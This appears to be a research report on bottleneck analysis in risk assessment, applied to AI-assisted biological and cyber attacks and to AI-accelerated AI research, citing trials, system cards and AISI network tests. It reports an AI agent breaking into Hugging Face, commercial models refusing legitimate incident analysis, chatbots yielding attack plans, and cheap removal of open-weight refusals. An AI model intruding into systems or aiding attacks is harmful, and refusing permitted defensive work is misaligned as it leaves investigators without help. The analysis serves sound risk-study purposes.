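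AI help can also change which route is best. If a model raised the third route's chance of success from 0.1% to 2%, that route would become the obvious choice, and the bottleneck that made the first route hard would no longer provide protection.

### How engineers find the limiting step

Real systems mix these structures, and engineers usually track them with fault trees, which use AND and OR gates. *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, defines a cut set as a set of components whose failure together makes the system fail. A cut set is minimal if no smaller set within it would also make the system fail.

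One example is a computer with two processors, three memory units, one power supply and one bus, the shared connection that carries data between the parts. It can survive the loss of one processor and one memory unit. Working through the gates gives six minimal cut sets: the bus alone, the power supply alone, both processors, and each of the three pairs of memory units.

Suppose each component has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. The computer's chance of failure is then about 2.03%, and the bus and the power supply account for roughly 98% of it. A third processor would make almost no difference, but a second power supply would cut the risk nearly in half. The list of cut sets makes this clear even without the numbers, because it shows which components can bring down the machine on their own.

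*Minimal Cut Sets*, a help page for ReliaSoft's engineering software, gives the rule of thumb that the more events a minimal cut set contains, the less vulnerable the system is to that combination. This works if the components are about equally reliable, but can mislead if they aren't. Three independent events that each happen 90% of the time will occur together 73% of the time, far more often than a single event with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that combinations of likely and nearly harmless events are often a greater threat to safety than a single rare mishap.

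Analysts can use the same method on an attack by treating the harm as the "failure" and the attacker's steps as the "components". The five-step chain has one minimal cut set with five members, so blocking any one step prevents the harm. If there are several routes, each is its own cut set, and the defender has to block at least one step in every route. Suppose criminals can enter a hospital's network through a software flaw or by tricking an employee, but either way must then move from the first computer to the one that holds the patient records. Blocking that movement would stop both routes, while repairing the flaw would stop only one.

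Cut sets show which combinations of parts matter. To rank the individual parts, engineers calculate importance measures. Andrews and Lunt's *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* covers two of the standard ones. Birnbaum's measure is the system's chance of failure when a given component is certain to fail, minus its chance of failure when that component is certain to work. For an attack, it is the attack's total chance of success when a given step is certain to succeed, minus the total when that step is impossible. In the five-step chain, the measure is 32.4 percentage points for the last step, 1.3 for the fourth and 0.72 for the first.

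The Fussell-Vesely measure is the probability that at least one cut set containing the component has occurred, given that the system has failed. In the computer example, it is about 49% for the power supply and 0.5% for either processor. In the five-step chain, it is 100% for every step, since no attack can succeed without all five. The two measures therefore differ in the same way as the last two columns of the table. Birnbaum's measure identifies the step where extra help would add the most danger, while the Fussell-Vesely measure shows that the defender could stop the attack at any step, so an analyst describing "the bottleneck" needs to report both.

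### A version for AI systems

Engineers can divide a power station into generators, breakers and cables, look up how often each one fails, and combine the figures. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that a modern AI model can't be divided this way. Nobody can list its components and their failure rates. It may also fail in a way its designers never considered, such as by meeting its stated objective through an unexpected method. They compare assessing its risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

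Wisakanto and colleagues examine four kinds of characteristic instead of components: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the tools, connections and surroundings that let it act, which largely correspond to access) and the areas of society where harm could occur. For each characteristic, the assessor holds the others fixed, raises that one to the highest level plausible for the system, and asks what new harms become possible. They call this bottleneck analysis. It mainly produces thresholds, such as the level of reasoning at which a system could manipulate people in sophisticated ways.

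This is close to asking what happens when one step in a chain becomes certain, but the assessor stops at a plausible maximum, which avoids the mistake of assuming that AI could perfect every step. The assessor also considers changes in society. For example, a modest decline in people's ability to work out together what is true might let an existing AI system do damage that it couldn't do before, even with the same abilities.

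Changing one characteristic at a time can miss a danger that depends on more than one. Suppose a harm requires both expert knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network, and the system has neither. Raising only its knowledge or only its access reveals no danger. The assessor finds the danger only by raising both together.

Wisakanto and colleagues therefore add a check on pairs of characteristics. They accept that some dangers need three. In their example, strong logical reasoning, detailed security knowledge and privileged access could together allow an attack plan that no two of them would. But twenty characteristics form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so they suggest looking for the larger combinations among threats already recorded or imagined.

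Assessors then trace pathways forwards, as in event trees, and backwards, as in fault trees. They might work forwards from a system's reasoning ability to a failure of vital infrastructure, or backwards from the mass manipulation of a population to its possible causes. They rate the likelihood and severity of each step in broad bands, because there is too little historical data to support exact probabilities.

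Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is defensible because the list of dangers is so uncertain. But when they described the method, the workbook that guides assessors through it was an early version still in its first user tests, so there was little evidence yet that different teams would identify the same bottlenecks, or the right ones. For now, the method is probably more useful for finding pathways than for ranking them.

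### Where the reasoning fails

Multiplication is exact only if each figure is the chance of completing a step given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Analysts often have success rates from separate tests of each step instead. Suppose the five figures in the attacker's chain came from such tests, and the 2% who managed the last step were experts who could also do all the others. The true total would then be 2%, about three times the estimate.

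The advice would also change. Helping non-experts with the fourth step would add no danger, because they would still fail at the fifth. A new obstacle at the fourth step might halve the success rate there but leave the total at 2%, if it stopped only non-experts. When the same people succeed at every step, only the last step matters, as in a process with one slowest part. Halving the success rate at any step halves the total only if the new obstacle is equally likely to stop people who would have finished the chain and people who would not.

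Defences can be linked too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, the collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. An attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the resulting congestion removed a safeguard, because pilots could no longer keep to separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Strengthening one layer of defence can also weaken another. For example, travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but delay research into a treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues left such interactions out of their formula and listed this as one of its limitations.

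People can also skip steps. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that some stages of a pathway may happen together and that a pathway may begin at a later stage. If one attacker in twenty could buy a working device, and so skip the 2% step while still needing the other four, the average chance of success across all attackers would rise from 0.65% to 2.2%. Most of the danger would then come from the few who could buy a device, and making the 2% step harder would not affect them.

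A route that nobody thought of is a worse problem than a skipped step, which is at least on the analyst's list. The missing route distorts the ranking as well as the total. If the listed routes add up to a 1.25% chance of success and a missing one has a 5% chance, every importance measure is calculated from routes that a well-informed attacker would ignore. Working backwards from the harm helps analysts find missing routes, because it leads them to ask what else could have caused it. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend leaving ample room in the estimate for unforeseen dangers, though nobody can calculate how much is enough.

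Fault trees also cannot represent feedback directly. Ruijters and Stoelinga's formal definition of a fault tree forbids circles of causes, and Stamatelatos and colleagues give guidance on cutting feedback loops so that a tree can represent the system. Cutting the loops may do little harm where a pathway runs mostly in one direction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats the use of AI to make weapons as such a pathway and considers traditional methods suitable for it. For pathways with loops and cascades, it recommends other techniques, such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which engineers developed to study how a whole system of controls can become inadequate.

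Splitting a chain into enough steps can make almost any outcome look improbable, because many people are reluctant to give each step a high enough probability. Ten steps at 90% each give a total of 35%. If the analyst splits every step in two, each half needs about 95% to keep the total the same. If the analyst puts 90% on each of the twenty smaller steps instead, the total drops to 12%, although the outcome is no less likely than before.

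According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave such a low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back that NASA turned away from numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Six of the seven missions that set out to land on the Moon did so, and all seven crews came home. This doesn't prove that the calculation was wrong, because engineers kept improving the spacecraft. But by turning away from numerical risk analysis, NASA lost a tool that could have helped it find weaknesses.

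Judging a scenario without breaking it into steps is also risky, because a vivid scenario can seem likely even when one of its steps is very weak. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step needs its own evidence. For example, showing that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't show that it could cause human extinction. An analyst can guard against both errors by estimating the overall probability directly as well as step by step, and looking for the reason if the two estimates disagree.

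The final problem arises when people multiply ratings instead of probabilities. Suppose an assessor scores an AI system from 0 to 1 on capability, autonomy, access, persistence (its ability to keep operating) and strategic skill, then multiplies the five scores. A system that scores 0 on autonomy and 0.9 on everything else gets a total risk score of 0. But a highly capable system that only answers questions could still help a malicious person cause great harm. Sienicki and Sienicki object that multiplication treats every factor as necessary, which an analyst would have to justify separately for each pathway. They note that a single action can have lasting effects even if the system doesn't keep operating, and that a system with no direct access to the outside world can still influence it through people who act on its output.

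This objection applies when a score for one pathway is used as a score for all of them. It doesn't apply to the five-step chain, where each step is necessary and a zero at any step would eliminate the risk from that route. Halving the probability of a necessary step also halves the risk from that route, but nobody knows how halving an autonomy score from 0.8 to 0.4 changes the risk.

Adding the scores would cause the opposite error, since a very capable system that nobody could use would still receive a high total. Sienicki and Sienicki prefer a separate function for each pathway, so their score for deliberate misuse leaves out autonomy. They also sketch a formula in which factors can strengthen or weaken one another and a zero on one factor doesn't force the result to zero. They present it only as an illustration, because they have no data to set its weights.

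## Where are the bottlenecks in AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks?

In biology, laboratory work still seems to limit what novices can do with AI help. The largest published trial did not find that models from mid-2025 helped novices finish a difficult sequence of tasks, although it was too small to rule out a useful gain and models have improved since. Cyberattacks need little or no physical work, and by April 2026 a model could take over a simulated company network without human help. Meanwhile, the hard part of defence had moved from finding software flaws to repairing them. The trial and the repair backlog support the view that bottlenecks matter, but the network tests show that more capable models can remove a bottleneck on their own.

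### A trial with 153 novices

AI models beat experts on several written tests of biological knowledge and planning. Such tests can't show whether someone who has never worked in a laboratory could turn a model's answers into a working experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

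The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and they used a stand-in that isn't known to cause disease. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which equipment and materials they needed. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

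Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI hurt performance and only weak evidence that it had no effect, since the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people with the internet alone. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that AI helped at all was about 85%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it makes better use of the data.

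The same statistical model estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing the whole sequence of three central tasks by about 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the single-task gain of 1.4 to each task would wrongly suggest that the chance almost triples. Gains on separate tasks don't compound when the same hard task stops nearly everyone, however much easier the others become.

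AI did help people get further. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and those who succeeded in the AI group did so about six days sooner. You would expect this pattern if AI eased the early steps but left a later bottleneck in place. It could also mean that more of the AI group would have finished with more time.

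### Was hands-on skill the limit?

Some of the evidence suggests that the bottleneck is skills people learn by watching and practising. Both the group with AI and the group without it named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used the models more heavily were not significantly better at growing cells.

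More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, far more than the organisers had expected. The task was expected to be hard because it depends on hands-on skill, such as keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants struggled much more with assembling DNA, which required analysing genetic sequences and choosing the right materials. The models often got these wrong. The AI group first requested materials sooner, but its requests were correct about as often as the other group's.

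So at least part of the bottleneck was a shortage of correct advice, not just the difficulty of physical work. A better model could supply that advice even if it couldn't teach anyone to handle a sample. Far more people than expected also failed the virus-production task, and the results don't show how many of them lacked knowledge and how many lacked practice. Participants could choose which tasks to attempt, and had to pass some before starting others, so the trial can't cleanly separate the effects of individual tasks.

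The low completion rates also limit what the trial can show about the sequence as a whole. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from these models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

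In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters also overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much AI would help. They predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. This is a reason for caution about surveys in which specialists estimate AI risks without an experiment to check their estimates.

The study's design could make a real attempt look easier or harder than it would be. The work was easier because it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, some tasks were simplified, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one project. But participants also worked alone, could not ask anyone for help and had only eight weeks, while a determined group might have more time and at least one trained member. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

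### What newer models change

The trial tested models that developers have since replaced several times. Evidence on their successors comes largely from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safeguards. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial of planning in virology. The control group scored an average of 0.27 out of 1, and people helped by a version of the model that could carry out multi-step work scored 0.68. People who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, down from 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

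That is a large improvement on paper, but if any one critical error would ruin the experiment, a plan with four will fail just as a plan with six would, unless someone corrects them all. A trained biologist might notice and fix the errors, but a novice would probably discover them only by failing, and each attempt in a laboratory can take days or weeks.

Anthropic uses CB-1 to mean the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 to mean the ability to help make new ones. According to the copy of its system card in *claude fable 5*, by June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

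Outside testers reached a compatible view of a rival model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model gave experts meaningful help on work with both peaceful and harmful uses, but people still had to make up for its limited judgement. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology* reports that OpenAI and the biosecurity firm Red Queen Bio tested GPT-5 on a tightly controlled version of DNA assembly, and that its proposals worked in real experiments. AI had helped the novices least with this kind of work, but they had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks of their trial and had nobody to tell them which of its suggestions were wrong.

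These results suggest that the bottleneck depends on who is attempting the work. Suppose success requires both a sound plan and competent laboratory work, and a novice has a 20% chance of getting the plan right and a 5% chance of carrying it out, or 1% overall. An expert facing an unfamiliar plan has the same 20% chance of getting it right but a 90% chance of carrying it out, or 18% overall. If a model raises the chance of a sound plan to 80% for both, the novice's overall chance rises to 4% and the expert's to 72%. Both chances quadruple, but the expert gains 54 percentage points and the novice gains three.

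These figures are invented, and the danger also depends on how many people of each kind would try. But they show why a trial that finds little benefit for novices and an assessment that finds a worrying risk from well-resourced groups can both be right. The evidence in biology supports the bottleneck view fairly well, because AI models' test scores rose a long way before there was any proof that novices could do much more with the models' help.

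The protection may not last. Hong and colleagues note that tools which automate laboratory work could remove a novice's need for practised hands. The change would come from access to these tools, even if the model's knowledge of biology stayed the same. Developers currently restrict access to some of their models' capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model released in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use and which blocks certain biology and security tasks, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions.

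### Where the effort goes in a cyberattack

Security analysts often divide a cyberattack into seven stages, using a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses these stages to examine where AI could reduce the resources an attacker needs. It argues that a high score on a hacking test doesn't tell defenders what to do, and that they learn more from knowing that AI has sharply reduced the resources needed for a stage that used to keep less capable attackers out.

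The researchers chose seven common types of attack, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and looked for the stages that demand the most time, money or skill. They then selected tests of whether an AI model could carry out those stages, and proposed combining the results into a score for how much the model reduces the time, money or skill an attack requires.

To find the expensive stages, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate how many working days it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of average skill would do the work without AI. The researchers then converted the days into money and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

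| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the tools | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain entry | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | Directs the foothold from outside | 3 | 6% |
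| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 18% |

The costs are concentrated in preparation, before the attacker touches the target's computers. The last stage's share depends heavily on one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, and falls from 18% to 11% without it.

The 10% threshold is low. If an attack's cost were spread evenly across the seven stages, each would account for about 14% and count as a bottleneck, although none would limit the attack more than any other. By Amdahl's law, the saving from making one stage cheaper can't exceed that stage's share of the total cost. In an attack with the average shares, making tool preparation free would lower a cost of $100,000 to about $64,000, and making reconnaissance free as well would lower it to about $45,000. These savings would help an attacker, but a well-funded one could probably have paid the full $100,000.

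A group with nobody able to prepare the tools has almost no chance of success, however easy the other stages are, so a model that prepares them makes the attack possible. The survey can't measure this effect because its hypothetical attacker is a Google specialist who can already carry out every stage. A better survey would repeat the exercise for attackers at several skill levels and ask where each would get stuck.

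The AI test results are now mainly of historical interest. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges, and concluded that AI was mostly adding speed and scale to attacks. The model passed 40% of the tests that required avoiding detection, but only about 6% of those that required exploiting flaws. The researchers noted that most security tests of AI concentrated on exploiting flaws, so testers could have missed progress in the later stages of an attack.

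### A simulated network of 32 steps

A model that does well at each stage separately may still fail to link them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test of this by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control. It estimated that this would take human experts about 20 hours.

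Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference between three and six. The later version also finished a second simulated network, modelled on industrial systems, that no model had completed before.

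The average number of steps completed understates this progress. It rose by about 40% between Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview, while the number of completed attacks rose from none to three. Small improvements at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its runs, and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. Reducing its failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore double its completed attacks, without a breakthrough at any particular step.

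Here, gains in capability removed the limit. AISI compared the models on the same network with the same goal, without help from a human expert. Analysts could still describe a missing ability, such as sustaining a long operation without losing track, as a bottleneck. But general improvement in the models supplied that ability without any change to the rules, the target or the users. The comparison can't show that capability matters more than other factors, because AISI deliberately held those factors fixed.

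A failed test can also mislead anyone looking for the limiting step. Mythos Preview at first failed on the industrial network, but AISI explained that it got stuck in sections made up of ordinary computers, so the test gave little evidence about whether it could handle the industrial equipment. The version that later finished the network showed that a model could handle both.

These were easy targets in important ways. The attacker started with access, so the tests left out the stages that accounted for most of the cost in the Google DeepMind survey. No defenders were watching, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. AISI was working on simulations with active defences, which should show whether detection is the next bottleneck.

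Detection could matter a great deal because software attacks are easy to repeat. An attacker with enough computing power can try again immediately, or try thousands of targets at once. A model that finishes 30% of its runs has an 83% chance of finishing at least one of five independent runs. In the biology trial, by contrast, about one novice in twenty completed the central tasks after eight weeks of work, and starting again would have taken more weeks, materials and laboratory space. But if the first failed software attack alerts the defenders, later attempts are no longer independent, and the advantage of repeating attacks shrinks.

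By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). The Dukakis Institute explains that a model meets this threshold if it can find and learn to use previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. If OpenAI's classification is right, a lack of expertise no longer reliably stops anyone with unrestricted use of such a model. Few people have such access, so much of the protection now comes from restricting it.

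### From finding flaws to repairing them

The backlog of unrepaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger clearly shows that the bottleneck for defenders has moved from finding flaws to repairing them. AI can also write repairs, but this does little to shorten the wait for volunteers to check each report and organisations to install each repair.

How much this delay matters depends on how quickly attackers can use a flaw once it becomes known. The table shows how long an average machine stays open to attack if organisations still take 358 days to deal with half of the flaws in outside components, and if they take 30 days. It assumes that they continue at the same steady rate after that, and that attackers need 30 days to work out how to use a newly announced flaw, or only one day with AI help.

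| Time to repair half of the machines | Attackers need 30 days | Attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 358 days | 487 days | 515 days |
| 30 days | 22 days | 42 days |

On these assumptions, repair is the bottleneck in defence. Faster repair cuts exposure by more than 90% whichever kind of attacker the organisation faces. When repair is slow, making the attackers 30 times faster adds only about 6% to the exposure, because they already had more than a year. The attackers' speed matters more once repair is fast, when it nearly doubles the remaining exposure.

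The table shows the number of days on which an attack is possible, not the number of attacks. An unrepaired machine comes to no harm unless someone capable of exploiting the flaw tries to. If AI made ten times as many people capable of this, the same backlog might lead to about ten times as many break-ins, even if no individual attacker became faster. The harm therefore depends on both slow repair and growing capability, and it may grow fastest when the number of capable attackers suddenly increases after a backlog has built up over years.

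Defenders also can't repair a flaw that only the attacker knows about. In that case, finding flaws is still the decisive step for both sides, and the defender's best hope is to find the flaw first or to limit the damage after a break-in. The bottleneck has therefore moved from finding flaws to repairing them for some defenders, but not all. It has moved for open-source maintainers, who have more known flaws than they can fix, and for the many organisations that are slow to install available repairs.

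Consistent with this, AISI told organisations to concentrate on regular security updates, strict access controls, secure settings and thorough logging. None of these requires an organisation to find new flaws. Updates fix known flaws. The other measures make the later stages of an attack harder to carry out or easier to notice, so they offer some protection even when the attacker has found a flaw that nobody else knows about.

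Defenders also have limited time to fix flaws. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software were among those working to secure it before comparable AI tools reached more people. Early access helps them find flaws sooner, but the benefit depends on how many they can repair, and how many users they can persuade to install the fixes, before those tools spread.

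Limits on access can hold back defenders too. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that they first tried leading commercial models, which refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, which they could run on their own computers. The commercial models probably had the necessary skill, so the bottleneck was a safeguard that could not distinguish investigators from attackers. One incident doesn't show that such safeguards do more harm than good, and Hugging Face recommended keeping them and having a vetted model ready for work they block.

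### Which models a major attack would use

A safeguard protects only against people who use the model it is attached to. In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem", an analysis that imagines a disaster has already happened and asks how it came about. The imagined disaster is an AI-enabled terrorist attack that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and one of the co-authors, set out its reasoning in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

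Casper expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, or a closed model with poor safeguards. The developer of a closed model controls all access to it, and can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs, and watch for users who repeatedly ask about the same dangerous subject. Casper considers a full set of such measures very secure, though not perfect. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can avoid most of them, and he estimates that retraining one to remove its refusals costs a few thousand dollars at most.

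Other researchers agree that open-weight models are technically difficult to safeguard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users of these models can trivially switch off external safeguards such as content filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that researchers have studied defences for open-weight models less thoroughly than defences for closed ones.

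Casper's argument about access also depends on capability. The most capable models are closed, and he estimates that open ones trail them by about six months. An attacker can use an open model immediately unless the attack needs abilities that only the best models have. In that case, the attacker must get past a closed model's safeguards or wait for open models to catch up. In the near term, Casper worries more about cyber attacks than biological ones. He thinks models at the level of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol might already be enough for large attacks on companies or infrastructure, but he is more uncertain about biological and chemical attacks because less of the research is public.

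An unrestricted AI model is most dangerous if it can also supply whatever step the attacker is missing, so the large number of such models is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 collections of files advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. The nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models, and every one that someone had stripped of its safety training failed. One small model from Meta scored 97 out of 100 before its safety training was removed and about 3 afterwards. But it was a 2024 model with modest abilities, and removing its refusals gave it no new knowledge. The test measured whether a model handed over what the user asked for, "not whether a person could act on it".

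The same test offers some evidence against a sharp contrast between open and closed models. Unmodified open and closed models scored similarly on average, so the closed ones can't all have had the thorough protection that Casper describes. This is why his prediction includes poorly protected closed models.

*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, reports that investigators at the US Government Accountability Office obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It also draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who described using major AI systems since 2023 to improve their weapons, tactics and secrecy. None of these uses had led to a mass-casualty attack of the kind that AI safety experts fear. But an armed group already has people, weapons and experience, so even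 ordinary advice may help it, much as better plans help a trained biologist more than a novice.

This fits the expectation in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that terrorists will rely mostly on widely available commercial and open tools, and that the effect will be cumulative rather than revolutionary. It fits the Belfer analysis less well, because if the most widely used closed models give workable plans to government investigators, a major attack could begin with one of them. Casper could reply that a plan for a conventional attack is far easier to obtain than help with a biological one. Developers do guard more closely against giving biological help.

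The prediction has a weakness that more evidence of this kind won't fix. If an attacker did use a leading closed model, most people would conclude that its safeguards had been poor, and the attack would count as support for the prediction. To find out whether well-protected models are safer, somebody would have to rate each model's safeguards and publish the ratings before an attack.

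## Does AI that writes code and runs experiments speed up AI progress as a whole?

AI that writes code and runs experiments has sped up AI progress at one company at least, though by much less than the gains in coding suggest. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive. Bottlenecks should produce a gap like this, because faster coding doesn't by itself speed up checking, judgement or the supply of computing power. Most of the evidence on how long the gap will last comes from Anthropic.

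### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and 80 of them go on writing code and running experiments. If AI makes that part ten times faster, it takes 8 hours. The other 20 hours don't change, so the project takes 28 hours and goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did the 80 hours' work instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never go more than five times faster. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, Amdahl's law says the whole goes faster by a factor of:

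1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Once coding is ten times faster, making it ten times faster again would raise the overall speedup from 3.6 times to only 4.8 times. Halving the other 20 hours instead would raise it to 5.6 times.

The law applies to a fixed mix of work, but people change what they do when part of it takes much less time. Researchers might replace an hour of careful thought with fifty quick trials, which would reduce the 20 hours. They might also write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before, so the amount of code would rise much faster than progress.

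### Can more labour make up for scarce computing power?

AI research needs computing power as well as labour, because researchers test ideas by training models. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can take another's place. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra labour is useless without more chips. At higher values, extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing smaller experiments. If labour *L* and computing power *K* start out equally important, a standard formula for research output is:

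output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity

The table shows what happens if AI multiplies labour while computing power stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.25 | 1.26× | 1.26× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | No limit |

Scarce computing power limits how much adding AI labour can speed up progress if, and only if, the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1. An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same results as Amdahl's law when AI speeds up half of the work.

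Nobody has established whether the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI research is above or below 1. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to infer it from changes in the relative prices of the two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that researchers may need bigger experiments as the models they are trying to improve get bigger. If ideas that work on small models usually work on large ones, a good researcher can test them with little computing power. If they don't, every useful test needs more computing power as models grow, and labour is a poor substitute for chips.

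There is a similar dispute about computing power for training the final model. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that better algorithms make the main phase of training 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones. A company that stopped buying chips might therefore gain little from its best new algorithms. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. If chips became the constraint, researchers might look for algorithms that suit smaller models instead.

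### What happened in ordinary software

Software companies adopted the same coding tools, and outsiders can see more of their output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autonomous coding agents and the simpler tools that preceded them together increased the number of saved changes by 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. In app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, while total usage did not increase.

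Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks later in the process and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This differs from the elasticity between labour and computing power, but the same formula applies. With equal weights, 2.8 times as much coding yields about 24% more output, which is close to the rise in releases. This match isn't independent confirmation, because the elasticity comes from the same study. Part of the gap might also arise because, for example, some teams release software on a fixed schedule and put more into each release.

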